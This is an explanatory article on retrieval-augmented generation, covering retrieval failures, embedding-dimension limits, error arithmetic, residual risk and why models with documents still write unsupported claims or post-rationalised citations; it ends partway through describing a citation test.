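# Residual risk and safety guarantees of retrieval-augmented generation systems

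## What is retrieval-augmented generation, and what could a guarantee about it promise?

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is a design for question-answering software in which a search step fetches documents and a language model uses them to write its answer. A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next piece from the text so far. Without a search step, it can draw only on what it learned in training, which may be wrong or out of date and will contain nothing about a client's files or yesterday's news. RAG supplies the missing text when a question is asked. RAG systems still make errors, although some vendors have sold them as a cure for hallucination, a loose term for false or unsupported statements.

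*Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020) introduced the method and its name with a system that answered questions from Wikipedia. Many current systems let the model search repeatedly and choose each query itself. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls this design agentic RAG.

### From a pile of documents to a cited answer

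Suppose an employee asks a company's staff assistant, "How many weeks of paid parental leave do I get?" The current leave policy grants 16 weeks, but an older edition that nobody deleted grants 12.

Before the employee types anything, the software cuts each document into passages, or chunks, because a whole handbook is too long to match against a single question. Lewis and colleagues cut Wikipedia into 21 million chunks of 100 words. OpenAI's *Assistants File Search*, the documentation of a tool that the company scheduled for shutdown in August 2026, lists chunks of 800 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), each sharing 400 tokens with its neighbour. The overlap helps because a fixed cut can separate related details. If the number 16 lands in one chunk and the condition "after one year of service" in the next, a search may return the number without the condition.

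An embedding model then turns each chunk into a vector, a list of numbers (256 of them by default in OpenAI's tool) that places the text as a point in space. Training draws questions and the passages that answer them together, so "time off after a birth" can lie close to "parental leave" although the two phrases share no words. When the employee's question arrives, the system turns it into a vector as well and looks for the nearest chunks. The part that selects passages is the retriever. In the one that Lewis and colleagues used, the probability of passage z for question x is

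p(z | x) ∝ exp( d(z) · q(x) )

where d(z) is the vector of the passage, q(x) is the vector of the question, and the dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results. The retriever keeps the k passages with the highest scores, five or ten during training, and drops the rest. A high score means that a passage resembles text that answers this sort of question. It carries no information about whether the passage is true or still in force, so the two leave policies may score almost the same.

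Tang and colleagues note that keyword search is often safer for rare strings such as identifiers and proper names. However, it fails when the question and passage use different words, so many systems run both searches and merge the two rankings. OpenAI's tool reworded the question for search and split complicated questions into several queries before doing this. A reranker then reorders the candidates to put the most relevant first.

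Next, the software pastes the question and the surviving chunks (up to 20 in OpenAI's tool) into the prompt, the text that the language model receives. OpenAI set the minimum relevance score to zero by default, so weak matches could reach the model unless a developer raised the threshold. The company warned that these matches could make answers worse.

The language model, or generator, now predicts the answer token by token from the question, the passages and the answer so far. The passages influence its predictions, but so does what it learned in training. Lewis and colleagues saw the effect of training when a version of their generator without retrieval, given only the opening words "The Sun", completed the title *The Sun Also Rises*.

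The last step is adding citations. A model can write its references as part of the answer, but it can also invent them. Anthropic's *Citations*, the documentation of a feature for Claude models, describes a stricter method. The software splits the supplied documents into sentences, and the model marks its sources in a fixed format. The software then converts each mark into a location in a document and copies the quoted words from there. The employee sees "You get 16 weeks" with a link to a sentence in the leave policy.

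An agentic system may search several times before it answers. *Agentic Search in the Wild* (Ning, Long and colleagues, 2026) analysed 14.44 million search requests that outside AI agents sent to one research search service between June and December 2025. Of the sessions with more than one search, over 90% had ten or fewer, and among these, fact-seeking sessions averaged about four searches. A second search can find evidence that the first one missed. But the system then needs a rule for when to stop, and a rule that stops it too early can make it miss evidence that another search would have found.

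### Found, supported, correct

An answer such as "You get 16 weeks" makes a claim, which is a single factual statement that a reader can check on its own. A claim is supported if it follows from the documents the system retrieved or cited, and correct if it is true in the world. Whether the retriever found the right document, here the current policy, is a separate question. A yes to any one of these three questions does not settle the other two, as some invented variations on the parental-leave answer show.

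| Passages the retriever returned | Answer | Right document found | Supported | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current policy (16 weeks) | 16 weeks | yes | yes | yes |
| Current policy (16 weeks) | 20 weeks | yes | no | no |
| Old policy only (12 weeks) | 12 weeks | no | yes | no |
| Sick-pay rules only | 16 weeks | no | no | yes |

The answer from the old policy is probably the hardest for the employee to catch, because the link opens a real company document that contains the number 12. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025), a study of commercial legal research tools, found an error of this type in Lexis+ AI. The tool gave "undue burden" as the legal test for abortion restrictions and linked a real case that has not been overruled. But that case described the test from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the US Supreme Court overruled in 2022. A lawyer who clicked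 the link and read the passage could have become more confident in the wrong answer.

In practice, systems also give correct answers without evidence. On Natural Questions, a standard test set, Lewis and colleagues report that their system answered correctly in 11.8% of the cases where no retrieved document contained the answer. They present this as an advantage over systems that can only copy out a span of text. It improves accuracy, but it helps less when a reader wants to verify the answer, since the retrieved documents do not contain it.

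A test that grades only final answers cannot separate these cases. Tang and colleagues point out that such a test also cannot show whether the retriever never fetched the evidence or the generator did not use it. Better search helps only when the retriever missed the evidence.

Researchers also define the key terms differently. Computer scientists often call an answer "grounded" when it sticks to the documents supplied, whatever their quality. Magesh and colleagues also require the cited source to be legally applicable. They call an answer "misgrounded" if it cites a source that does not support it or does not apply. Their example is the true statement that the US Constitution protects same-sex marriage, cited to *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning. They count misgrounded answers as hallucinations, along with false ones. Someone who uses "hallucination" only for invented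 court cases would count neither kind, and would report a much lower rate for the same tool.

### How the errors add up

Suppose, with invented figures, that the retriever finds the evidence for 90% of questions. Answers are wrong 4% of the time when the evidence is there and 40% of the time when it is missing. Out of 1,000 questions, the 900 with evidence yield 36 wrong answers and the 100 without it yield 40. The total is 76, or 7.6%:

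0.90 × 0.04 + 0.10 × 0.40 = 0.036 + 0.040 = 0.076

More than half of the errors come from the 10% of questions on which the search failed. A generator that never erred when it had the evidence would eliminate the other 36 errors, but these 40 would remain, so 4% of answers would still be wrong. Better reading alone cannot reduce the error rate below that. Perfect search with the original generator would also leave 4% of answers wrong, but only because of the numbers chosen here.

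Abstention, which means declining to answer or saying that the documents do not settle the question, can also reduce errors. If the system declined all 100 questions without evidence, only the 36 errors would remain, but employees would lose 60 answers that would have been right. This assumes that the system would recognise every time that the evidence was missing.

The calculation also assumes that the 4% and the 40% stay the same when the retriever improves. Questions for which search fails may be harder to answer even with the right page, in which case better search would help less than the calculation suggests. The example also counts only wrong answers as failures, so a right answer with a useless citation counts as a success.

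### Residual risk

ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), also known as Guide 51, is an international guide for people who draft safety standards. It defines residual risk as "risk remaining after risk reduction measures have been implemented", where risk combines the probability of harm with its severity.

By that definition, the 7.6% in the example is an error rate, not yet a residual risk. Risk also depends on the severity of the harm, so two systems with the same error rate can carry different risks if one gives wrong room numbers and the other gives wrong drug doses. The chance of avoiding the harm matters too, so a reader who checks the source in time lowers the risk without changing the error rate. "Harm" has to be interpreted a little loosely to fit RAG, because ISO/IEC define it as injury or damage to health, property or the environment, which doesn't neatly cover a lost lawsuit or a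 missed month of leave.

Under the same definitions, safety is freedom from risk that is not tolerable, and what is tolerable depends on the context and what society currently accepts. Every product has some residual risk. ISO/IEC therefore advise against using "safe" as a label, because the public tends to take it as a promise of no risk at all. They recommend "protective helmet" instead of "safety helmet", for example. The label "hallucination-free" can be misread in the same way.

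The guide also ranks the measures. Designers should first remove hazards through the design, then add guards, and only then rely on information for users. In the staff assistant, deleting the old leave policy would be a design change, a filter that blocks unsupported claims would be a guard, and a line asking employees to check the answer would be information. ISO/IEC do not accept information as a substitute for the other measures, because users may not follow it.

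Residual risk also depends on whose protective measures are counted. Electropedia's *residual risk* (2013), an entry in an online vocabulary of electrical engineering, separates the risk left after the designer's measures from the risk left after the user's. A law firm that reads every cited case before filing faces less residual risk than if it relied on the tool alone. A vendor that assumes such checking when it calls its tool reliable is taking credit for risk that its customers reduced.

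### Four kinds of assurance

Strictly speaking, a guarantee is a statement that an error is impossible or stays below a stated rate, along with the conditions under which that holds. People also use the word more loosely, so a buyer offered a guarantee could be getting any of four things.

One kind of guarantee is a property built into the software. If the program makes every link from its own list of stored documents, every link will open a real document, barring a bug, including for questions that were not in the test. Anthropic gave this sort of assurance in a May 2026 version of its documentation, which said citations were "guaranteed to contain valid pointers to the provided documents". This is about as firm as assurances get, but it is narrow. A valid pointer can lead to the wrong document, or to a sentence that does not support the claim. Some claims may also have no pointer. In the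 November 2026 version, Anthropic tells developers who extract data fields to check that each field has a value and at least one citation, because the software guarantees neither.

Magesh and colleagues show that an answer can link to a real case and still be wrong. They asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional, and it linked to a real case that a different judge had written. The citation was "hallucination-free" only in the narrow sense that the case exists.

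A measured error rate describes how a system did on one set of questions, under one definition of error. The 17% to 33% that Magesh and colleagues found for three legal tools is one example. The invented 7.6% is another, if a tester really counted 76 wrong answers in 1,000. A measured rate can cover what a built-in property leaves out, including whether claims are correct. But it applies only to the questions tested, and it may shift when the vendor changes the model or users ask about other topics.

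A statistical bound extends the measurement to questions not yet asked. If a system makes 76 errors on 1,000 randomly drawn questions, a statistician could state with 95% confidence that its underlying error rate is below roughly 9%, provided that later questions come from the same source as the tested ones. The bound describes the average over many questions, so the employee cannot use it to determine whether the answer about parental leave is wrong.

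Finally, a contract or a law can attach consequences to errors. A supplier may promise a refund or agree to cover losses, and a court may hold a company to what its software told a customer. These remedies determine who pays for an error and may give the supplier a reason to improve the system, but they do not by themselves make any answer more accurate. If the maker of the staff assistant agreed to compensate every misinformed employee, 76 in every 1,000 would still get the wrong answer.

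## Why does the system fetch the wrong documents, and can better search prevent it?

In *Seven Failure Points When Engineering a Retrieval Augmented Generation System*, Barnett, Kurniawan and colleagues (2024) list seven failures from three systems they built: an assistant for reading research papers, a tutor for university students and a biomedical question-answerer they tested on 1,000 questions. Three of the failures keep the evidence from reaching the language model. The answer may not be in the collection, the retriever may rank it too low, or the software may drop it while shortening the results to fit the prompt. The other four arise after the model has the text, such as when it overlooks an answer in the prompt.

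The list shows where the evidence was lost more than why a search ranks the wrong passage above the right one. Some invented questions to the staff assistant illustrate the main reasons.

### How the right passage goes missing

Better search cannot help when the documents don't contain the answer. If an employee asks how much leave adoptive parents get and no policy covers adoption, the retriever still returns its nearest chunks, which describe leave after a birth. Barnett and colleagues warn that a system can wrongly answer a question that is related to its documents but not answered in them. Somebody has to write the missing policy, or the system has to decline to answer.

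Cutting documents into chunks can also separate a rule from its exception, as with the 16 weeks and the one-year condition. If the exception begins "This does not apply to fixed-term contracts", its chunk may never mention leave, so a search about leave may well miss it. Larger chunks keep more exceptions with their rules, but they also bring in more irrelevant text.

Questions with similar wording can have different meanings. "Can I cancel my leave?" and "Can the company cancel my leave?" share most of their words, but the answer to one may be useless for the other. A useful document can also barely resemble the question, as with a maths problem and the theorem that solves it. Some of these misses are systematic. *With Argus Eyes* (2026) found that off-the-shelf retrievers have blind spots for particular entities, and that a simple test can predict them. If a company's product fell into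 one of these blind spots, searches for it would fail repeatedly, even if the retriever's average score were good.

A passage can match the question perfectly and still be out of date or apply elsewhere, like the old leave policy or the policy of the company's German office. This is a serious problem in law, where courts overrule cases and rules differ between states. Besides deleting old documents, a company can label each chunk with a date and a country so that the software can exclude chunks with the wrong labels before it searches. This works only if someone keeps the labels accurate.

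Some questions need several documents. The answer to "Can I take parental leave straight after a sabbatical?" depends on two policies, but the top five results may all come from the parental leave policy.

Finally, the right passage may rank just below the cut-off. *Principled Context Engineering for RAG* (Chakraborty, Yang and colleagues, 2025) measured this on a test collection called NeuCLIR. Keeping the 30 best-scoring snippets for each question preserved 76% of the relevant ones, and keeping 25 preserved 68%. A language model decided which snippets were relevant, and the researchers checked a tenth of its labels by hand. *Towards Dependable Retrieval-Augmented Generation Using Factual Confidence Prediction* (Geissler, Carella and colleagues, 2026) found that a keyword retriever often failed to place the correct chunk in the top ten on two sets of financial questions.

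### The limit on a single vector

Most vector search gives each chunk one vector of fixed length. *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval* (Weller, Boratko and colleagues, 2025) argues that this limits which combinations of documents a search can return, whatever the question.

Suppose, for example, that each vector has two numbers and a length of one, so that it is a point on a circle. Four documents sit at north, east, south and west. A question is also a point on the circle, and the retriever returns the two nearest documents. Those two are always neighbours, so the retriever can't return north and south together, whatever the question. It can return only four of the six possible pairs. Moving the documents around the circle doesn't help, because the nearest two will still be neighbours. With 46 documents on the circle, the retriever could return only 46 of the 1,035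 possible pairs.

A third number turns the circle into a sphere. Four documents can then sit at the corners of a triangular pyramid, and all six pairs become reachable. Longer vectors therefore allow more combinations. To find out how long they must be, Weller and colleagues suppose that a search over n documents must be able to return every possible set of k. They also require a gap of at least 2γ between the lowest score in the set and the highest score outside it, since a tiny lead would disappear when software rounds the numbers. The argument then runs as follows:

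1. Take two different sets, S and T. Some document i belongs only to S, and some document j only to T. The query for S must score i above j by at least 2γ, and the query for T must score j above i by at least 2γ.
2. The vectors of i and j have length one, so they are at most 2 apart. The two queries can only reverse the scores by this much if they are themselves at least 2γ apart.
3. A ball of radius γ around each query therefore overlaps no other such ball. All of them fit inside one large ball of radius 1 + γ.
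4. In d dimensions (d being the number of numbers in the vector), volume grows with the d-th power of the radius. The large ball has room for at most (1 + 1/γ)^d small ones.

There must be at least as much room as there are sets, which gives

C(n, k) ≤ (1 + 1/γ)^d, or d ≥ log C(n, k) / log(1 + 1/γ)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k documents from n. For a million documents and γ = 0.1, which Weller and colleagues consider roughly typical, returning any two documents takes at least 12 dimensions. Any ten take 52, any hundred take 425 and any thousand take 3,296. The 256 dimensions that OpenAI's tool used by default are enough to satisfy this bound for ten results. The bound becomes a practical obstacle when users want long lists in arbitrary combinations, such as every contract that meets one of several unrelated conditions.

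### What the LIMIT test found

Weller and colleagues built a test set, LIMIT, to test how well real embedding models retrieve many different combinations of documents. It contains 50,000 invented profiles, such as "Jon likes Hawaiian pizza, sports cars…", and 1,000 questions of the form "Who likes X?", each with exactly two correct answers. All the answers come from the same 46 people, and the questions cover nearly every possible pair of them.

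These questions are simple, but leading embedding models struggled to put even 20% of the right profiles in the top 100. Even when the researchers kept only the 46 people, the best model placed fewer than 60% of the right profiles in the top two. BM25, a standard keyword method, scored nearly perfectly on the full set.

Weller and colleagues attribute the failures to vectors with too few dimensions, and models did improve with more dimensions. However, one of their own experiments suggests another cause. When they let a program choose the vectors freely using the correct answers, 12 dimensions were enough for the 46 profiles. The models that failed had between 1,024 and 4,096 dimensions.

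Later mathematical work also suggests that having too few dimensions is seldom the main problem. Wang, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *R2k is Theoretically Large Enough for Embedding-based Top-k Retrieval*, proved that about 2k dimensions are enough to return any k documents, however large the collection. Their proof assumes exact arithmetic, and they acknowledge that computers round numbers. Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues (2026), in *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?*, addressed rounding by seeking the largest possible gap between the scores of wanted and unwanted documents. They found that the number of dimensions needed grows in proportion to k log(n/k), where n is the number of documents in the collection, so a collection can grow a thousandfold while the number of dimensions grows far less.

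In *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard*, Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026) kept the document vectors fixed on 20 datasets and used a program to search for the best possible vector for each question, given the right answers. On nearly every dataset, these vectors could retrieve at least 95% of the right documents. The vectors that embedding models produced for the questions rarely retrieved more than 50%, and often retrieved less than 25%.

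So the documents usually sit in usable places, and the model fails to put the question near them. Training on examples did not solve this. On BRIGHT, a test set of questions that require reasoning, a trained Qwen3-Embedding-4B retrieved 98% of the right documents for the questions it was trained on and about 25% for new ones. Other training methods may do better, as Wikum and colleagues acknowledge. Their ceiling also overstates what a model could achieve, because a program that knows the answers can find vectors that no model could work out from the question. Still, buyers should not expect longer vectors alone to fix search.

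The mathematical limit does matter for some tasks. *Retrieval Needs Multivectors* (2026) proves that for certain patterns of relevance, a single vector would need exponentially many dimensions, while a method that gives each text several vectors needs far less space. These multi-vector models typically keep one vector per token and match each word of the question to the closest one in the passage. In the tests by Wikum and colleagues, one of them found 99.8% of the right profiles on new LIMIT questions after training, against 6.8% for Qwen3-Embedding-4B. Multi-vector models take more storage, since an 800-token chunk may need hundreds of vectors instead of one.

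### Combining, reranking and reading more

VentureBeat, a technology news site, reported that Weller and colleagues advise developers to combine vector search with keyword search, as many systems already do. When the researchers replaced the items in the small LIMIT set with synonyms, such as "spectacles" for "glasses", BM25's score fell by more than 89% and a Qwen3 embedding model's fell by 38.9%. A combined search can find a passage that either method ranks highly. It helps little when the evidence shares neither words nor obvious meaning with the question, or when both methods rank the old leave policy higher.

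A reranker reads the question and a passage together instead of comparing separate vectors for each. Weller and colleagues tested this approach by giving the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro all 46 profiles and all 1,000 questions at once, and it answered every question correctly. But a reranker can only reorder what the first search found. On the full LIMIT set, the best embedding models found about 20% of the right profiles in their top 100 results, so even a perfect reranker working from those 100 would miss about 80%. Reranking is most useful when the first search finds the evidence but ranks it too low to be included in the prompt, such as in 40th place when there is room for ten passages.

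Discarding low-scoring passages carries a similar risk. On one of the financial question sets, Geissler and colleagues found that this filtering lowered answer consistency, as graded by a language model, from 65.3% to 49.7%. Filtering improved the answers on several other sets, where the retriever's scores were more reliable.

Newer models accept longer prompts, which lets developers move the cut-off or do without one. Barnett and colleagues got more accurate answers from their tutor when they doubled the space from about 4,000 to 8,000 tokens. A company with a single handbook may be able to include all of it, which would also keep rules together with their exceptions. The Wikipedia collection that Lewis and colleagues searched, at 2.1 billion words, is too large for this. Extra text can also distract the model. When Chakraborty and colleagues removed about 22% of the retrieved text, a score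 for factual quality rose from 0.69 to 0.72, a small but statistically significant gain. A longer prompt also doesn't solve the problem of outdated documents, because if it contains both leave policies, the model still has to determine which one applies.

### Letting an agent search again

*Beyond Semantic Similarity* (Esfandiarpoor, Osmulski and colleagues, 2026) measured how much repeated search by an agent improves results on BRIGHT and on ViDoRe v3, a set of questions about business and government documents. The top ten results were scored with nDCG@10, which runs from 0 to 100 here and gives more credit for relevant documents nearer the top. All scores within a row below use the same embedding model.

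| Test set and embedding model | One search | Agent with gpt-oss-120b | Agent with Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViDoRe v3, stronger | 64.4 | 66.4 | 69.2 |
| ViDoRe v3, weaker | 55.8 | 62.4 | not reported |
| BRIGHT, stronger | 38.3 | 41.3 | 50.8 |
| BRIGHT, weaker | 19.6 | 33.9 | not reported |

The agent helped in every case, and it helped the weaker embedding models most. The model running the search mattered too. On ViDoRe v3, Claude Opus 4.5 searched 9.2 times per question on average and gpt-oss-120b only 2.4 times, which may explain part of the difference between their results. Both models are old as of late 2026, so current ones may score higher. But repeated search was slow, averaging 107 seconds per question compared with 0.67 seconds for a single search, and the agent read about 764,000 tokens per question.

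A capable agent can partly get round the limit on single vectors, because the limit applies to one search at a time. In the compass example, an agent could search near north, then near south, and keep one document from each search. This works if the agent can split the question, as it can with "Compare parental leave in Norway and Spain". "Who likes quokkas?" is harder because it can't be split, rewording it will probably produce a similar vector, and the agent doesn't know the two names it is looking for. If the agent also has keyword search, it can look for the word "quokkas".

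Sen, Kasturi and colleagues (2026), in *Is Grep All You Need?*, tested agents with that kind of tool on 116 questions about long conversations. Some runs allowed only vector search and others only grep, a program that finds exact strings and patterns. When the results went straight into the prompt, grep scored higher than vector search with all ten combinations of model and agent software, by margins from 1.7 percentage points (two questions) to 23.3. The best grep runs answered 93.1% of the questions correctly and got eight wrong.

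These results support the view that agents can do some tasks without vector search, but they don't show that keyword search is enough in general. In the researchers' own agent software, every run began with 15 results from vector search, including the runs labelled grep-only. The software around the model also made a large difference. Claude Opus 4.6 with grep scored 93.1% in one program and 76.7% in another. GPT-5.4 fell from 93.1% to 55.2% when the search results went into a file that it had to open, although the questions and documents were the same. A vendor could therefore lose most of the benefit of better search by changing other parts of the software.

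For the invented system in the previous section, which found the evidence for 90% of questions, suppose that repeated search raised this to 95%. If nothing else changed, the error rate would fall from 7.6% to 5.8%:

0.95 × 0.04 + 0.05 × 0.40 = 0.038 + 0.020 = 0.058

The remaining questions would probably include those the collection doesn't answer and those where the first search seemed to succeed. An agent that finds "12 weeks" in the old leave policy has a clear answer from a company document and no obvious reason to search again.

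## Why does a model with documents in front of it still write unsupported claims?

The staff assistant can have the current leave policy in its prompt and still answer wrongly. In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4o enough information to answer 63 test questions, and it got eight of them wrong. This is partly because a language model has no separate step for looking things up, and the finished sentence doesn't show whether a word came from the passages or from training.

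### When the passage contradicts the training

A model that saw many handbooks in training may lean towards 12 weeks of parental leave even when the passage in the prompt grants 16. In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) tested whether models follow their training or the text in such conflicts. They assembled 1,294 questions on subjects such as drug doses, Olympic records and recent news, each with a text that contains the answer. They asked each model every question first without the text and then with it, often after changing the answer in the text to something slightly or absurdly wrong. The six models date from 2024 or earlier, so the measured rates are out of date.

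When the text was right and the model's unaided answer was wrong, GPT-4o followed the text 90.3% of the time and kept its own answer 4.1% of the time. When the text was wrong and the unaided answer was right, GPT-4o followed the text 60.8% of the time and Claude Opus 31.3%. In this test, models seldom chose an answer from training over a correct passage. They far more often copied a wrong passage, which produces a supported but incorrect claim, like the 12 weeks from the old leave policy.

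Whether a model follows a document can depend on the size of the document's error. When asked for the maximum daily dose of olanzapine, an antipsychotic drug, GPT-4o answered 20 mg without a document. It answered 30 mg when given the original text, which stated that dose, and 45 mg when the text was changed to that false figure, but it went back to 20 mg when the text gave 3, 12 or 300 mg. Models also followed the text less often when they were more confident in their unaided answers. In the subject where this effect was strongest, a 10-point rise in the probability of a model's unaided answer went with a 4.5-point fall in how often it followed the text.

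Wu and colleagues tried to use this. Their program compared the probabilities of the answers given with and without the text, after adjusting for the almost always high probabilities of answers given with a text, and kept the answer that scored higher. GPT-4o's accuracy on the conflicts rose from 61.5% to 75.4%. Cases where it copied a wrong text fell from 30.4% of all conflicts to 10.7%, but cases where it kept a wrong answer of its own rose from 2.1% to 8.5%. That would be a bad trade for a staff assistant with a well-kept handbook. Because the researchers planted the errors, these figures don't measure how often such conflicts arise in ordinary use.

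### Signs of the conflict inside the model

In *ReDeEP*, Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024) looked for the same conflict in the internal calculations of Llama 2 and Llama 3 models, which are also old now. These models process text in layers, each with two main parts. Attention heads carry information from earlier tokens, including those in the passages, to the position where the model is about to write. Feed-forward blocks add associations that the model learned in training. Both add their results to one running list of numbers, from which the model predicts the next token.

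The researchers scored each part. For an attention head, they took the 10% of passage tokens that the head weighted most heavily and measured how closely the model's internal representation of those tokens matched that of the token it was writing. For a feed-forward block, they measured how much the block changed the model's next-word predictions. They then compared the scores for answers that human labellers had marked as sound with the scores for answers that contained unsupported or contradictory material.

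In the smallest Llama 2 model, 1,006 of the 1,024 attention heads had higher scores on the sound answers. The feed-forward blocks in the later layers changed the predictions more on the bad answers than on the sound ones. To test whether these differences were more than correlations, the researchers added noise to the heads that copy text from the prompt and amplified the later feed-forward blocks. This reduced the probability of the sound answers much more than the same interference did elsewhere in the model. Sun and colleagues conclude that the heads sometimes miss the right words, but more often they pick them up and the model loses the information before it writes the answer.

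A detector built on the two scores reached an AUC of 0.75 to 0.82 on these labelled answers, depending on the model. AUC is the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen bad answer a higher risk score than a randomly chosen good one, so random guessing would score 0.5. The result is useful evidence about the mechanism, but the detector is too weak to use as a filter that has to catch nearly every error.

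*FACTUM* (2026), a study of wrong citations, argues that the attention score mixes the documents with the system's instructions and the user's question, and that the method behind the feed-forward score doesn't reliably read a model's internal state. *RAGognizer* (2026) trained a model to detect its own unsupported statements. Its AUC was 0.94 when the passages contradicted what the model had learned in training, but only 0.69 when there were no passages, so the signal seems to depend largely on having a text to compare with. All these methods need access to the model's internal numbers, which a company that rents a closed model usually doesn't have.

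### Merging, trimming and filling in

Many unsupported claims don't involve a conflict between the documents and what the model learned in training. For example, a model can wrongly combine facts from different documents. Suppose the retriever returns the British leave policy, which grants 16 weeks, and the German one, which lets parents split their leave into three blocks. The assistant might write, "You get 16 weeks, which you can split into three blocks." Each half comes from a real policy, but no employee is entitled to both. A model can also fail to combine facts that do belong together. Joren and colleagues found wrong answers where the prompt contained every necessary fact, but the model didn't connect them or did the arithmetic wrong.

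A model can also drop a qualification. If the policy grants 16 weeks "after one year of service" and the assistant tells a new employee "You get 16 weeks", almost every word of the answer appears in the source. Software that compares the wording of answers and passages can easily miss the omission. Shen (2026), in *Evidence Graph Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested such a comparison on answers from six old models. For GPT-4, the bad answers resembled the passages more than the good ones did. One bad answer, about cleaning under a laptop's keys, followed the passages' wording closely and got a perfect score. The test set probably contained only about six bad GPT-4 answers, so the pattern is suggestive at best, but it is plausible that such comparisons have this weakness.

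Sometimes the model fills a gap in the passages. In another of Shen's examples, Llama-2-13B answered a question about a Tizen device by bringing up a SIM card that no passage mentioned. *Hallucination-Aware Multi-Agent RAG via Internal Attention Rewards* (Jia, Chang and colleagues, 2026) gives a milder example. A system asked when the Eiffel Tower was completed correctly answers 1889 from its passage. It then adds, with no support from the passage, that construction took two years, two months and five days and required over 18,000 iron parts and 2.5 million rivets.

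Jia and colleagues blame training that rewards a system for overlap with a reference answer, because this reward hardly penalises additions. Adding details can lower the overlap score, but a supported detail lowers it as much as an unsupported one. When they added a penalty based on the model's attention heads, the share of answers with unsupported claims was 3.3 to 10.7 percentage points lower than with the strongest similar system, depending on the model.

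More text in the prompt makes it easier for a model to miss the evidence. When Wu and colleagues added four related documents to the correct one, Claude Opus's accuracy fell from 93.9% to 84.3%. GPT-4o's fell by only about two points, so models differ a good deal, and current ones may cope better. With the extra documents, GPT-4o also copied the original text less often when it was wrong, in 38.3% of cases instead of 58.2%.

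Finally, the error may start in the question. If an employee asks, "Now that parental leave is 20 weeks, when do I have to apply?", the assistant can find the right deadline but fail to correct the mistaken 20 weeks. The documents may support every sentence of its answer, but the employee still comes away misinformed. Lexis+ AI's answer about the fictional Judge Wilgarten was a more serious case. Joren and colleagues excluded false-premise questions from their tests, so their error rates don't cover this problem.

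### When the passages fall short

To separate bad reading from missing evidence, a researcher needs to know whether the passages were good enough. Joren and colleagues call the context (the text supplied with a question) sufficient if, given the information in it, the question has a plausible answer, even a false one. The old leave policy is therefore sufficient for "How many weeks do I get?", because it gives a clear answer, although the wrong one. Under this definition, a system can check sufficiency before anyone knows the right answer.

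Passages are insufficient if they are contradictory, incomplete, or ambiguous without enough information to resolve the ambiguity. "Ali lives in Paris" doesn't establish which country Ali lives in, because there is a Paris in Texas. If the text adds that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille, it becomes sufficient. The reader may combine facts but not invent a link, so "Bob's mother was born in New York" is insufficient for a question about Bob's birthplace.

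People used this definition to label 115 difficult questions and their passages. Gemini 1.5 Pro matched 93% of their labels when given one worked example and told to list the steps and assumptions behind the question and work through them before deciding. Checking whether the known right answer appeared somewhere in the text matched 81%.

The researchers then ran five models on the same 115 questions. The passages were sufficient for 63 of them and insufficient for the other 52. The remaining answers in each case were correct.

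| Model | Sufficient: wrong | Sufficient: declined | Insufficient: wrong | Insufficient: declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.2% | 11.1% | 36.5% | 53.8% |
| GPT-4o | 12.7% | 4.8% | 15.4% | 61.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 14.3% | 1.6% | 40.4% | 50.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 17.5% | 4.8% | 19.2% | 73.1% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 25.4% | 3.2% | 34.6% | 55.8% |

Each question counts for nearly two percentage points, so small differences mean little, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet made two errors when it had the evidence and 19 when it didn't. When the context was insufficient, all five models still declined more often than they answered wrongly. On three larger test sets, whose passages Gemini labelled, models tended to answer wrongly more often than they declined.

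On those larger sets, the best models answered 35% to 62% of questions correctly even when the passages were insufficient. Some of these questions had yes-or-no answers that a model could guess, and for others the passages supplied one fact and the model had learned the next in training. A system that always declined when the passages were insufficient would lose all these correct answers. The researchers instead combined the sufficiency label with the model's own estimate of its confidence and had the system decline when the result fell below a chosen threshold. This raised the share of correct answers among those given by 2% to 10%.

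Joren and colleagues had difficulty training a small model, Mistral 7B, to decline when its context was insufficient to answer the question. They took 2,000 training examples and replaced the answer with "I don't know" in 400 that had insufficient context. On one test set, the share of questions the model declined fell from 11.8% to 2.2% after training, and the share it answered wrongly rose from 59.4% to 74.8%.

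All of these models are old, but the problem persists in newer ones. In *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) gave 39 open-weight models (counting reasoning and non-reasoning modes separately) the same question twice, once with the evidence and once with the key information altered so that the passage no longer answered it. They told the models to answer only from the passage.

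Gemma-4-31B answered 23.0% of the questions that its passages had no evidence for, and declined 7.5% of those that they did answer. Qwen3.6-27B answered 27.9% of the questions without evidence, and 56.6% with its reasoning mode on, but reasoning lowered the figure for Qwen3.5-9B from 32.1% to 17.3%. Olmo-3-7B answered only 12.2% of the questions without evidence, but it also declined 48.4% of those with it. Any answer without evidence counts as a failure in these figures, even if it is true, and the figures don't cover closed models such as Claude or GPT.

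Zhang and colleagues also found that training could shift a model along this trade-off. More examples with answers made it answer too readily, and more examples of declining made it decline too often. If the answerable questions came from one dataset and the unanswerable ones from another, the model could learn to recognise the dataset instead of checking the passage.

### Citations added after the fact

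A model may produce a claim from its training and then cite a passage that matches, even though the citation suggests that the claim came from the source. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) calls this post-rationalisation, and calls a citation faithful only if the retrieved document supports the statement and helped to cause it. For example, the statement "The capital of Germany is Berlin" can cite a page that confirms it even if the page had no influence on the answer. Some systems write the answer first and search for sources afterwards, so their citations can't be faithful in this sense.

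The researchers tested Command R+, a model that the company Cohere trained to answer from documents with citations. They proceeded as follows:

1. They gave the model questions from Natural Questions with five passages each and collected its cited answers.
2. They picked a short phrase that the model had cited, such as "Emperor penguin", and pasted it without any context onto the end of another document.
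3. They ran the question again with the altered document in the prompt and checked whether the model now cited that document for the phrase.

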